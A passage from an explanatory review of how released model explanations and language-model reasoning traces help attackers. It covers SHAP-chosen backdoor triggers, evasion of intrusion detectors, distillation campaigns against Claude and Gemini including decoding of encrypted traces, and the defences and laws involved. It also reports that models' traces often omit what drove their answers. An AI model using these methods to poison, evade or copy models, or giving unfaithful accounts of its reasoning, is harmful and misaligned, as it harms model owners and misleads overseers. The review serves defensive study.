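The same caution applies to a 91% evasion rate reported for intrusion detectors. Vasquez, writing on the website Live in the Future, gives this rate for attackers who change only the two or three features with the highest SHAP values. The detectors use XGBoost, a popular kind of tree ensemble. She credits the figure to Alani and colleagues by way of a systematic review, so it is third-hand. The figure is also weak evidence about the danger of releasing explanations unless one knows where the SHAP values came from and how often the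 attack would succeed without them. An attacker with the detector on their own computer could calculate SHAP values even if the owner released none, and could test changes without limit.

### Poisoning

In backdoor poisoning, the attacker uses the explanation to choose the trigger pattern. A model is slow to learn a trigger built from features it barely uses, so the attacker would have to plant more examples. Developers of malware detectors often train on files that outsiders supply, so an attacker can plant examples without breaking into anything.

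In a 2021 USENIX Security paper, Severi and colleagues used SHAP to choose the file features that made up the trigger. Nadeem and colleagues report that this made the attack up to three times as successful as one that used a greedy algorithm to choose features without any explanation. That is the best case, and it could mean a rise in the success rate from 10% to 30% or from 30% to 90%, which would be very different threats to a company that sells a malware detector.

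The comparison shows that knowing which features matter helps the attacker, but not that this knowledge has to come from the target. The attacker chooses the trigger before the poisoned model exists, so the explanations must come from another model, which could be an earlier version of the detector or a surrogate that the attacker trained on similar files. If a surrogate ranks the features in much the same order, withholding the detector's explanations would not stop the attack. A direct test would compare how many planted files are needed for triggers chosen with the target's SHAP values and for triggers chosen with a surrogate's.

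A surrogate may be more useful for poisoning than for evasion. An evasion attack requires an accurate direction in which to change one particular input, and the surrogates in Quan and colleagues' experiment estimated that direction poorly. A poisoning trigger only has to use features that are informative for the model in general, and two detectors trained on similar files are likely to share many of those features.

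Explanations can also help attackers poison models that classify graphs. Xu and colleagues, whose work Nadeem and colleagues summarise, used one explanation method, GNNExplainer, to identify which part of the graph to attack. They used another, GraphLIME, to identify which features to change there and what values to give them.

According to Nadeem and colleagues, Kuppa and Le-Khac (2021) used counterfactuals to find the malware features that most affected a security classifier's decision, then built training examples around those features to poison the model efficiently. They also used counterfactuals for model copying and membership inference. This is a more direct use of explanations than choosing a trigger with SHAP, because a counterfactual shows which change would make the classifier accept a malicious file. But an attacker can also generate counterfactuals from a surrogate model.

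### Two citations in economics

Economists cite Kuppa and Le-Khac, and Galli and colleagues, when they mention the danger that explanations could help attackers. Only some of the cited work supports this claim.

Kuppa and Le-Khac (2021) show attackers using explanations against a model. Their earlier paper, *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security* (2020), is about attacking the explanation methods themselves. Pachl and colleagues cite Kuppa and Le-Khac for an attack that changes both the prediction and the explanation without any knowledge of the model or of how it produces explanations. An attacker might want this if an analyst reads the explanation before deciding whether to trust the prediction. Abdukhamidov and colleagues' related attack on image classifiers looks for an image that gets the wrong label while its explanation stays close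 to the original. Pachl and colleagues report that this attack succeeded often and needed few queries.

In *Reliability of eXplainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Perturbation Scenarios*, Galli, Marrone and colleagues (2020) study how far explanations remain reliable when someone has altered the input. A survey by Pachl and colleagues lists the paper among attacks that change the explanations of images, not among attacks that use explanations to change predictions. The survey misclassifies Severi and colleagues' backdoor as an attack on explanations, when SHAP was a tool in that attack, but its classification of Galli and colleagues' paper agrees with the paper's title. The paper is relevant to whether an analyst should believe an explanation of a suspicious input, but it is not evidence that seeing an explanation helps an attacker fool the model.

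## Do the reasoning traces of language models create the same weakness?

A separate method such as SHAP produces the explanations for the models described so far, but a language model can write its own. Many recent language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers call this text a reasoning trace or chain of thought.

Suppose the invented lender replaces its formula with a language model that has learned the same rule. For the applicant who scored 42, its trace might read: "Start with 30. Income adds 24, making 54. Debt takes off 18, leaving 36. Three years in the job add 6, making 42. That is below 50, so refuse." A trace released with the decision is an explanation like any other. An attacker who knows that the applicant's income was 30 can divide 24 by 30 to get the weight on income, do the same for debt and years in the job, and recover the whole rule from one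 reply.

Reasoning traces don't contain a large language model's billions of parameters, so in practice the attacker uses traces to train another model. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model without permission is a form of model extraction.

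Unlike a Shapley value, a reasoning trace helps produce the decision, because the model reads its earlier tokens as it writes later ones. But the trace may leave out the factor that decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The lender's model could likewise refuse an applicant because of her postcode but mention only her debts in its trace.

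### What a student learns from the steps

During distillation, the student learns to predict the teacher's text token by token. If the attacker has only the question x and the answer y, the student learns from y alone. If the attacker also has a trace r of n tokens, training raises the quantity

$$\log p(r, y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p(r_k \mid x, r_1, \ldots, r_{k-1}) + \log p(y \mid x, r)$$

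where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's text. The sum has one term for each token of the trace. A trace of 5,000 tokens therefore corrects the student 5,000 times, whereas the answer "refuse" corrects it about once.

Many of those tokens are easy to guess, so the count exaggerates the benefit. The content of the steps matters more. The answer "refuse" fits any rule that turns this applicant down, including one that rejects everybody with debts above £11,000, but the step "income adds 24" excludes most of those rules. Each step is also easier to learn than the whole calculation. A student that goes straight from three numbers to a decision must learn the multiplications, the sum and the pass mark together, and a wrong answer doesn't show which part it got wrong.

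The student also learns to write out its own steps. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so writing down 54 and then 36 lets it use more computation on a hard problem and build on earlier results.

In *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), Hsieh, Li and colleagues had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, write a short rationale for each training example. They then trained small student models either with labels and rationales or with labels alone. On e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, students trained with rationales on an eighth of the examples beat students trained with labels alone on all of them. The students didn't have to write rationales when tested, so the advantage here came from better training and not from extra computation at test time.

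Those rationales were far shorter than the traces of current models. Li, Cao and colleagues used long traces in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025). They trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on about 17,000 of them, and its score on a 30-problem mathematics competition from 2024 rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. When they repeated the training with altered traces, wrong final answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2%, while shuffling or deleting steps lowered it much more.

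The student apparently learned how to organise a solution, such as when to split a problem up or go back and check, and picked up little from the details of any one calculation. This helps explain why an unfaithful trace can still be useful to someone copying the model. An auditor wants to know what caused the teacher's answer, whereas the copier only needs text that leads a student to good answers. (A wrong trace is not the same thing as an unfaithful one, so the experiment supports this only indirectly.)

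### The reported campaigns

Companies that sell access to large language models say that competitors already distil them on a huge scale. In February 2026, Google (2026) reported frequent extraction attempts by private companies around the world. Google normally shows users only summaries of its Gemini models' traces, and in one case attackers tried to obtain the full reasoning. They sent more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, and Google's systems countered them automatically. Google did not name the attackers.

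The same month, OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives that the Chinese company DeepSeek was distilling OpenAI's models. According to the letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, Chinese companies had gone beyond collecting traces and were also generating artificial training data, cleaning it and training their models on preferences between answers.

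The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes more campaigns. The table combines figures from both reports.

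| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Sought reasoning traces, according to Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July | Yes |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | Yes |
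| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | Not mentioned |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Not mentioned |
| SenseTime | None | No figure | Not mentioned |

Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic had measured, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or over 800 per account. Anthropic says Alibaba turned Claude's traces into training data for its Qwen models.

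MiniMax focused instead on coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers so it could use the grades to train its own model. It also asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind completed answers. This reconstructed reasoning may not match what produced the answers, but DeepSeek apparently considered it useful for training.

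The totals overstate how many traces the labs took. Over ten days in June, Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in the part of Zhipu's system that dealt with extracted traces, out of more than 3 million that it attributed to the company. In most of the 3 million, Claude cleaned up material that Zhipu had already collected. In another ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies as if they came from its Kimi model, saving some of the exchanges for training. Xiaomi ran its users' conversations with its own models through Claude to produce better training data.

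### How far outsiders can check

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are reporting attacks on themselves, from logs that outsiders can't inspect, so it is debatable whether these campaigns should count as documented incidents. The companies also have commercial and political reasons to publicise the problem. Anthropic, for example, uses its February findings to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The attacks are also hard to attribute, because the accounts were fraudulent and much of the traffic came through resellers. Anthropic says it linked the February campaigns to the labs through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies.

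The gains to the accused labs are even harder to establish. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called them "meaningful" and "substantial" in the Fox News article *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company couldn't measure them precisely. A lab that trained on Claude's output also did its own research, and outsiders can't retrain its model without that output to see how much difference it made.

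The American government has backed the companies. In April 2026 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios warned that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning about the campaigns, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and list the extraction of reasoning among the methods. They also say that MiniMax distilled reasoning in late 2025, which Anthropic's reports don't mention.

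An apparent error in this advisory makes it less reliable as evidence. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Their list of distilled models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so either the dates or the list must be wrong. And if the agencies relied on the companies' own logs, the advisory does not independently confirm the companies' claims.

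China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation was a common practice, including among American companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, which wrote the article. The Chinese newspaper Global Times objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had provided no evidence.

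Distillation is common, but that doesn't rebut the allegation that thousands of fraudulent accounts were used. The ministry issued a denial but did not address the individual campaigns. Outside researchers have recovered protected reasoning from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which makes the reported extraction technically plausible but doesn't show who did it or how much they took.

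### Hiding the trace

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning traces instead of the raw traces. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces as reasons, and acknowledged that hiding them had disadvantages.

Google and Anthropic now normally provide summaries too. A summary shows the user roughly how the model approached the problem but leaves out most of the tokens that a student model would learn from. Anthropic also sends back an encrypted reference to the full trace so that Claude can use its earlier reasoning later in a conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek found ways to turn these references back into readable text. Another lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the lab used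 the successful ones in a larger campaign.

Anthropic has since restricted what customers can do with the protected reasoning. New accounts on its programming interface can no longer alter certain earlier parts of a conversation when they use Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, and older models with weaker safeguards cannot read the newer models' traces. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the trace. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes these rules and two classifiers designed to detect extraction attempts.

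On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence showed a fall of about 90 to 99% in the data that distillers harvest. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* explains that this figure refers to the number of reasoning tokens extracted. It comes from Anthropic's own platform, and no outsider has audited it. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will work against new techniques.

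A large percentage cut may still leave enough to train on. Cutting 151 million exchanges by 99 per cent would leave about 1.5 million, and Li and colleagues needed only about 17,000 traces for a large improvement in mathematics. A lab trying to match a leading model in every field would need many more, but Anthropic says its tests found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Counting reasoning tokens would also fail to detect a lab that switched from training on traces to training on final answers.

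Such a lab could use an openly available reasoning model to fill in plausible steps for those answers. Exposing the traces therefore adds to the leakage only to the extent that the original steps are more useful than these substitutes. Neither Hsieh and colleagues' experiment nor the public evidence on the campaigns measures that difference. The labs' persistence suggests that the original steps are worth considerable effort to obtain, and Anthropic calls them the most valuable kind of data for distillers in a passage quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

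### Altering replies and blocking accounts

A company can also leave the trace visible but make it less useful for training other models. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this. A language model often has several about equally good candidates for its next token. The method uses a small stand-in for the student, the model that would be trained on the trace, to estimate how much each candidate would help it learn. It then steers the teacher, the model producing the trace, away from the most helpful candidates. In tests, the students did much worse, while the teacher lost less accuracy than it would have from simply adding randomness. The company has to guess what the student will be like, and stronger alterations reduce the teacher's accuracy more.

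The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering replies only for suspected distillers, which would spare most customers. But an honest customer whom the company wrongly suspects could get worse answers and not know to complain. Attackers are better prepared to notice the changes, since the agencies report that some Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

Account controls are meant to stop the collection before it produces much data. A single distillation request can look like ordinary work, so Anthropic searches for thousands of similar requests across accounts that share payment methods or timing. It bans the accounts and can demand proof of identity where it sees signs of abuse. But banned labs have come back. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

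Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, to make repeated attempts expensive. It says its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. If that rate is per request, a developer who sends a million legitimate requests could still have up to a thousand blocked, and might have to pay for some of them. Clubic reports that some developers also had to rewrite their software to fit the new restrictions. According to The Tribune, Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and given up significant revenue as a result.

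None of these controls stops a lab from buying records of other people's conversations, a loophole that Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) calls hard to close. According to Anthropic, SenseTime got some of its training data this way, from intermediaries that logged their users' exchanges with Claude. Hiding traces still helps, because a log can contain only what the service returned.

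### What users and auditors lose

A user who sees the full trace can find the step at which an answer went wrong. If the lender's model counted an applicant's three years in her job as two, she could point to the line and ask for a correction. A summary that mentions "employment history" wouldn't reveal the mistake. Business customers also pay for reasoning tokens that they can't read, so they can't tell whether those tokens were useful.

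When traces are hidden, an auditor loses a chance to catch improper reasons. If the lender's model wrote that an applicant's surname suggested she was foreign, the full trace would be strong evidence of discrimination, but a model-written summary might leave that line out. A full trace without such a line would prove little, because models often omit what influenced them. Hiding traces therefore hinders the search for evidence of wrongdoing more than it weakens claims that a system is fair.

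The company can still read all the traces. It could give auditors access under contract without publishing them, but the auditors would then depend on the company they are examining for complete records. Independent researchers who want to test whether traces are faithful would need the same permission or have to study models with open traces.

### Private data in traces

Traces can also expose private information that a model handles. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) studied models acting as personal assistants, which had access to a user's private details and had to decide which were appropriate to share. Reasoning for longer made the models more cautious in their final answers, but it also led them to repeat more of the private details in their traces. A developer who checks only the answers could conclude that the system protects privacy, even though anyone who obtains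 the traces can read the details left out of the answers.

Encryption doesn't remove this risk if someone later finds a way round it. Software developers often save whole exchanges with a model, including the encrypted reasoning, and publish them with their code. From 315,320 such blocks in public repositories, researchers recovered 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys. The people affected may never have known that the blocks could be read. Researchers also warn that traces can contain harmful material that a model's safety training keeps out of its answers.

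The private data in Anthropic's account of the campaigns came from user conversations that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi sent to Claude. Anthropic found names, email addresses, company documents and working passwords in those conversations, so hiding Claude's reasoning would not have protected them. The users had trusted these companies with their data, and the companies passed it to Anthropic in order to copy Claude.

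## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A lender usually owes a refused applicant some explanation, so it can't withhold explanations entirely, as a company can with a language model's reasoning traces. The lender can still change how it trains the model, what the explanations contain, who may request them and how long it keeps copies of them. Each measure protects some of the people and property at risk but not others, so a provider's claim to offer "privacy-preserving explanations" is uninformative unless the provider specifies what they protect.

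### Protecting the training records

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a computation releases. To train a model this way, the software works out how each record would change the model's weights, caps the size of that change, and adds random noise to the total. Let M be the training procedure, D and D′ two datasets that differ by one person's record, and S any set of models that training might produce. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

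$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure, such as one in 100,000. If δ is ignored, one person's record can make an outcome at most about 10.5% more likely at ε = 0.1, 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and 22,000 times as likely at ε = 10.

This inequality limits how well membership inference can work. If S is the set of models that would lead an attacker to call a particular applicant a member, the probability on the left is the attack's true-positive rate and the one on the right is its false-positive rate. An attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 1% can find at most about 2.7% of members at ε = 1 and 20% at ε = 3. At ε = 10 the bound is above 100%, so the inequality gives no useful limit at that false-positive rate, although real attacks often fall well short of the bound.

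Differential privacy limits what a trained model can reveal about any one training record, and the limit holds whatever anyone later does with the model. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2020) notes that this guarantee extends to explanations computed only from the privately trained model, such as gradients. It does not cover a counterfactual that is somebody's real record, because the software retrieves that record from the raw data.

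The price is accuracy. The table combines tests by Patel and colleagues with those in *Explanations Leak*, by Ezzeddine and colleagues.

| What the model predicts | Accuracy without privacy | At the strictest setting tested | At ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | 83.6% | 52% (ε = 0.5) | 81% |
| Facial expression | 84.3% | 51% (ε = 0.5) | 80% |
| Whether a person's eyes are open, from EEG readings | 96% | 82% (ε = 1) | 90% |
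| Which building a person is in, from Wi-Fi signals | 100% | 40% (ε = 1) | 86% |

At ε = 0.5, the film-review model is barely better than chance. The looser setting keeps most of the accuracy but may give little protection. On the EEG data, ε = 10 lowered the model's accuracy by six points, while the membership attack without counterfactuals was still right 57% of the time, down from 58%.

Counterfactuals weakened the protection further. At ε = 3, they raised the same attack's accuracy from 27% to 79%, higher than the 77% it reached with counterfactuals against a model trained without privacy. The generator had used the training records directly, so the model's privacy guarantee did not cover the counterfactuals. The 27% is odd, because if half the tested records were members, an attacker could reverse every answer and be right 73% of the time. The low figures are therefore poor evidence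 that private training worked well without counterfactuals.

Private training can also change the explanations. Oksuz and colleagues report that in Liu and colleagues' tests, private training reduced membership inference but could badly damage both predictions and explanations. *Explanations Leak* reports that private training hardly changed the distance to a counterfactual on the EEG data, but a short distance to the boundary of a less accurate model is not much of a benefit.

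Differentially private training doesn't protect a new applicant, because their record is in neither D nor D′. If the invented lender trains privately and ends up with the same weights, a thief can work out the applicant's income from a stolen report as easily as before. The model is also just as easy to copy, because differential privacy hides the influence of single records on the weights but doesn't hide the weights themselves.

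### Private explanations of single decisions

Some explanation methods need real records, for instance to measure how the model treats people similar to the applicant. Patel and colleagues designed a private method for this case. It fits a linear model to the target model's outputs on real records, giving most weight to those nearest the applicant. The fitting is done in small steps, with noise added to every step.

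The more records there are, the less noise each step needs. The main tests used large datasets of about 1.5 million census records and 8.8 million film reviews. At ε = 0.1 per explanation, the five words the private method ranked most influential in a review included, on average, 3.9 of LIME's top five. Reducing ε to 0.01 made the approximation error on the census data about 22 times as large. A lender with a few thousand customers would have to accept much noisier explanations or a much larger ε.

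Each explanation also uses up part of a total privacy budget. Simple addition gives a total of ε = 15 for 1,500 explanations at ε = 0.01 each. A tighter calculation gives a total between 2 and 3, but the total still grows with every reply. Patel and colleagues slow this growth by reusing earlier explanations. If a new query is very close to an old one, the software returns the old explanation without using any more of the budget. Otherwise it starts from the most suitable earlier explanation, which usually reduces the number of noisy steps needed. In their tests, roughly the first 100 queries accounted for most of the budget used.

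When the budget runs out, the software stops using the records and builds new explanations from those it has already released. These are less accurate, but the service can keep answering indefinitely. An attacker who had collected the released explanations could do the same calculation, so this last stage shows that private explanations can help someone imitate a model. Patel and colleagues say that model copying is not their focus. All customers share one budget, so a hostile customer could exhaust it and leave everyone else with the less accurate explanations.

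### Private counterfactuals

In *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024) tested differential privacy as a defence against model copying. They trained only the counterfactual generator with differential privacy and left the target model unchanged. The attacker, who knew nothing about the data, submitted up to 1,000 random inputs and trained a surrogate model on the counterfactuals returned.

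On a dataset of loan applicants, an attacker using ordinary counterfactuals reached a fidelity of about 82% after only 50 queries. The table shows the effect of making the counterfactuals private, and how much an average counterfactual raised the model's probability for the desired outcome.

| Dataset | Fidelity without counterfactuals | Fidelity with private counterfactuals | Probability gained, ordinary | Probability gained, private |
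|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applicants | 57–79% | 60–83% | 24 points | 12 points |
| Card fraud | 60–81% | 63–82% | 70 points | 45 points |
| House prices | 59–75% | 59–68% | 63 points | 68 points |

In these tests, an attacker with private counterfactuals copied the model only slightly better than one with none, so the defence removed most of the extra leakage from counterfactuals. For house prices, the private counterfactuals made the surrogate worse, though a sensible attacker would then ignore them and train on the model's ordinary replies. The defence worked by making the counterfactuals worse, since differential privacy does not guarantee protection against copying. Ezzeddine and colleagues report their noise settings but not ε, so the strength of the guarantee for the training records is also unknown.

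The effect on applicants is uncertain. On the loan data, the private counterfactuals halved the gain in probability and fitted the real data about as badly as random inputs did. But Ezzeddine and colleagues measured this only on counterfactuals for random inputs, so the generator might still help real applicants.

### Noise on attributions

A service can also compute an ordinary explanation and alter it before release. The most encouraging results of this kind come from Ben Hmida and colleagues, who used capping, masking and noise to cut membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%. These methods target the properties that reveal membership, so they may not work against copying.

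Noise can fail badly as a defence. In a data-free copying attack by Yan and colleagues, as described by Oksuz and colleagues, the attacker trained the surrogate on generated images, using the target's predictions and explanations. The defender slightly altered each explanation with a method that attackers normally use on images. This changed the surrogate's accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points on photographs of house numbers and 0.65 on CIFAR-10. Perhaps the altered explanations kept the structure that the surrogate needed, or perhaps the surrogate learned mostly from the predictions. A defence that visibly changes an explanation may therefore hardly affect the attack. Protecting only the predictions also fails. Liu and colleagues' attack still reached AUCs of 0.872 to 0.885 against MemGuard, which uses this approach.

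Independent noise has another weakness, which is that an attacker can average it away. Suppose the lender adds noise with a standard deviation of 4 points to the income attribution. Each point corresponds to £1,250 of income, so one reply leaves an uncertainty of about £5,000. If the attacker averages n replies, the remaining noise is

$$\sigma_n = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 100 replies it falls to 0.4 points, or £500. If the lender stored its first answer and repeated it for identical applications, the attacker would get around this by changing the income by £1 each time. A better rule is to give similar applications the same noisy answer. Patel and colleagues' software does this when it reuses an old explanation, although they introduced reuse to save privacy budget.

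Averaging out the noise is mainly an option for attackers who can make their own queries. A thief with one stolen report has only one noisy copy of the explanation, and can't request another without knowing the answers on the form. Noise could therefore still protect the person in the report, even if it is almost useless against someone copying the lender's model.

### Changing or choosing the reasons

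*XRand* (2022), by Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, proposes a defence against attackers who build a backdoor trigger from the features that a malware detector most strongly associates with harmless files. It randomly reorders some of these top features, favouring swaps that do little damage to the explanation, then adjusts the explanations of individual files to match the new order. The randomness satisfies local differential privacy, applied here to the features in the list rather than to people in a dataset.

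Oksuz and colleagues note that the published tests cover only backdoors. *XRand* also can't scramble the feature ranking from a surrogate model, which may be all the attacker needs to choose a trigger. Hiding the ranking may do nothing to prevent copying, since Autolycus did just as well on average with a random ranking.

Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, instead keep every explanation true. Their method, Faithful Defense, is for models made of logical rules. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with debts above £20,000, and anyone with both an income below £25,000 and less than two years in the job. An applicant refused under both rules could truthfully be given either as the explanation. If the lender has already disclosed the debt rule to other people, repeating it gives an attacker no new information about the model.

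Zhong and colleagues treat the choice of explanations as a set-cover problem, where the goal is to cover as many cases as possible with a limited number of sets. Here, roughly, the sets are explanations and the cases are the decisions they account for. An explanation covers fewer new cases the later it is added, a property called submodularity. For the standard form of the problem, repeatedly adding the set that covers the most new cases gives at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

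A faithful rule still reveals information, because it determines the outcome for everyone it covers. An attacker can also train a surrogate model on the lender's decisions without reading any reasons. The method doesn't apply to neural networks, because their decisions don't come from a list of rules.

### Limiting queries

A cap on requests works against attacks that need many requests, such as Miura and colleagues' data-free copying. It also slows an attacker who has no explanations and must train a surrogate model on the lender's decisions.

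Limiting the number of queries does little when each reply reveals a lot. One gradient reveals the weights of a linear model, and Pawelczyk and colleagues' membership attack needs one counterfactual per person. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that copying a model with few queries can look like ordinary use, and that an attacker can divide the queries among many identities. If the limit is 20 explanations per account, 50 accounts are enough for 1,000 queries.

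Monitoring can also fail if an attacker spreads queries across many accounts. PRADA, a detector by Juuti and colleagues, checks whether the distances between a customer's queries follow the pattern expected of ordinary use, so it needs a series of queries from one customer. Lenders are better placed than most online services because they already check applicants' identities and few people apply for 20 loans. However, monitoring can wrongly flag brokers, researchers and auditors, who have good reasons to submit many similar cases.

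### Looking after reports

To keep stored reports from being stolen, Oksuz and colleagues recommend that companies control who can open them, give each employee only the access they need, encrypt the files, log their use and set limits on how long to keep them. These are ordinary data security measures, but a company may not apply them to a list of attributions that contains no name or income. The lender also cannot control the applicant's own copy.

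An explanation of the whole model needs testing before publication, because the owner can't recall it. The table sets out where each defence stops.

| Defence | What it mainly protects | How an attacker can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Private training | Training records | Use explanations that draw on raw records; take an applicant's report; copy the model |
| Private local explanations | Records used to compute explanations | Collect them to imitate the model; take an applicant's report |
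| Private counterfactuals | The model, in tests so far | Train a surrogate on predictions |
| Noise or masking | Whatever the tests covered | Average repeated replies; explain a surrogate instead |
| *XRand* | The ranking of features | Rank the features with a surrogate |
| Faithful Defense | A rule-based model | Train a surrogate on decisions |
| Query limits | The model | Use many accounts; take a stored report; study a published explanation |
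| Access and retention rules | Applicants | Query the service directly; find a report that its owner shared |
| Testing before publication | Training records and the model | Attack the live service |

An insider who can compute explanations directly from the model can bypass most of these defences, so the owner also has to restrict access to the model and its training data.

### How little may a provider explain?

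The surest way to reduce leakage from released explanations is to include less information in them, but the law sets a minimum. In the European Union, data-protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case in which a mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

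The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that a company might satisfy the duty by saying how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

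The invented lender therefore doesn't have to publish its weights or send exact Shapley values, but it can't refuse to explain merely because its model is secret. The Court's suggestion is close to a counterfactual, and the lender could round the figure by saying that an income about £10,000 higher would probably have been enough. The applicant loses little from the rounding, and an attacker doesn't get an exact point on the decision boundary, although someone who can apply repeatedly could still find one.

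Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that significantly affect a person and rest on certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring. The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The 2027 date is therefore the relevant one for credit scoring.

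Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its start date appears unchanged. But it depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, which appears to be among the postponed provisions. Someone refused a loan may therefore be unable to rely on Article 86 before December 2027, though the data-protection right already applies.

American credit law requires less detail. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The invented lender could write "income, length of employment, level of debt" without revealing any weight, threshold or attribution.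 An attacker would learn at most a ranking, but the applicant wouldn't learn that £40,000 would have been enough.

The same rules limit some of the technical defences. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered, so the lender can't randomly replace one with a factor that played no part. It also can't follow Faithful Defense if the least revealing true reason isn't a principal one. Even modest noise could be a problem, because it could reverse the order of the refused applicant's attributions for employment and debt, which were −4 and −3. The lender also can't delete everything at once, because Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications and the reasons for refusing them for 25 months.

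## Has anyone been attacked this way outside research?

Every defence has some drawback for a lender, so its managers will want to know how likely an attack is before they adopt one. Experiments can show that an attack works under certain conditions, but not whether anyone outside a laboratory has the motive and the means to try it. The table sorts the evidence by how closely the conditions resemble a real attack.

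| Level of evidence | What it can establish | Main findings about explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | An attack must succeed if the stated assumptions hold | Milli and colleagues' recovery of a two-layer network from gradients; Toma and Kikuchi's exact recovery of a person's features from Shapley values |
| Laboratory test | An attack works on models and data that the researchers chose | Almost all the results on copying, membership inference, evasion and poisoning |
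| Test on a commercial service | An attack works on the output of a vendor's own explanation tool | Luo and colleagues' recovery of features from models they deployed on Google's and Microsoft's clouds |
| Researchers' attack on a deployed product | An attack works against a product that customers use | The recovery of hidden reasoning from language models; attacks on Proofpoint's email filter and the Cylance antivirus program, which did not rely on released explanations |
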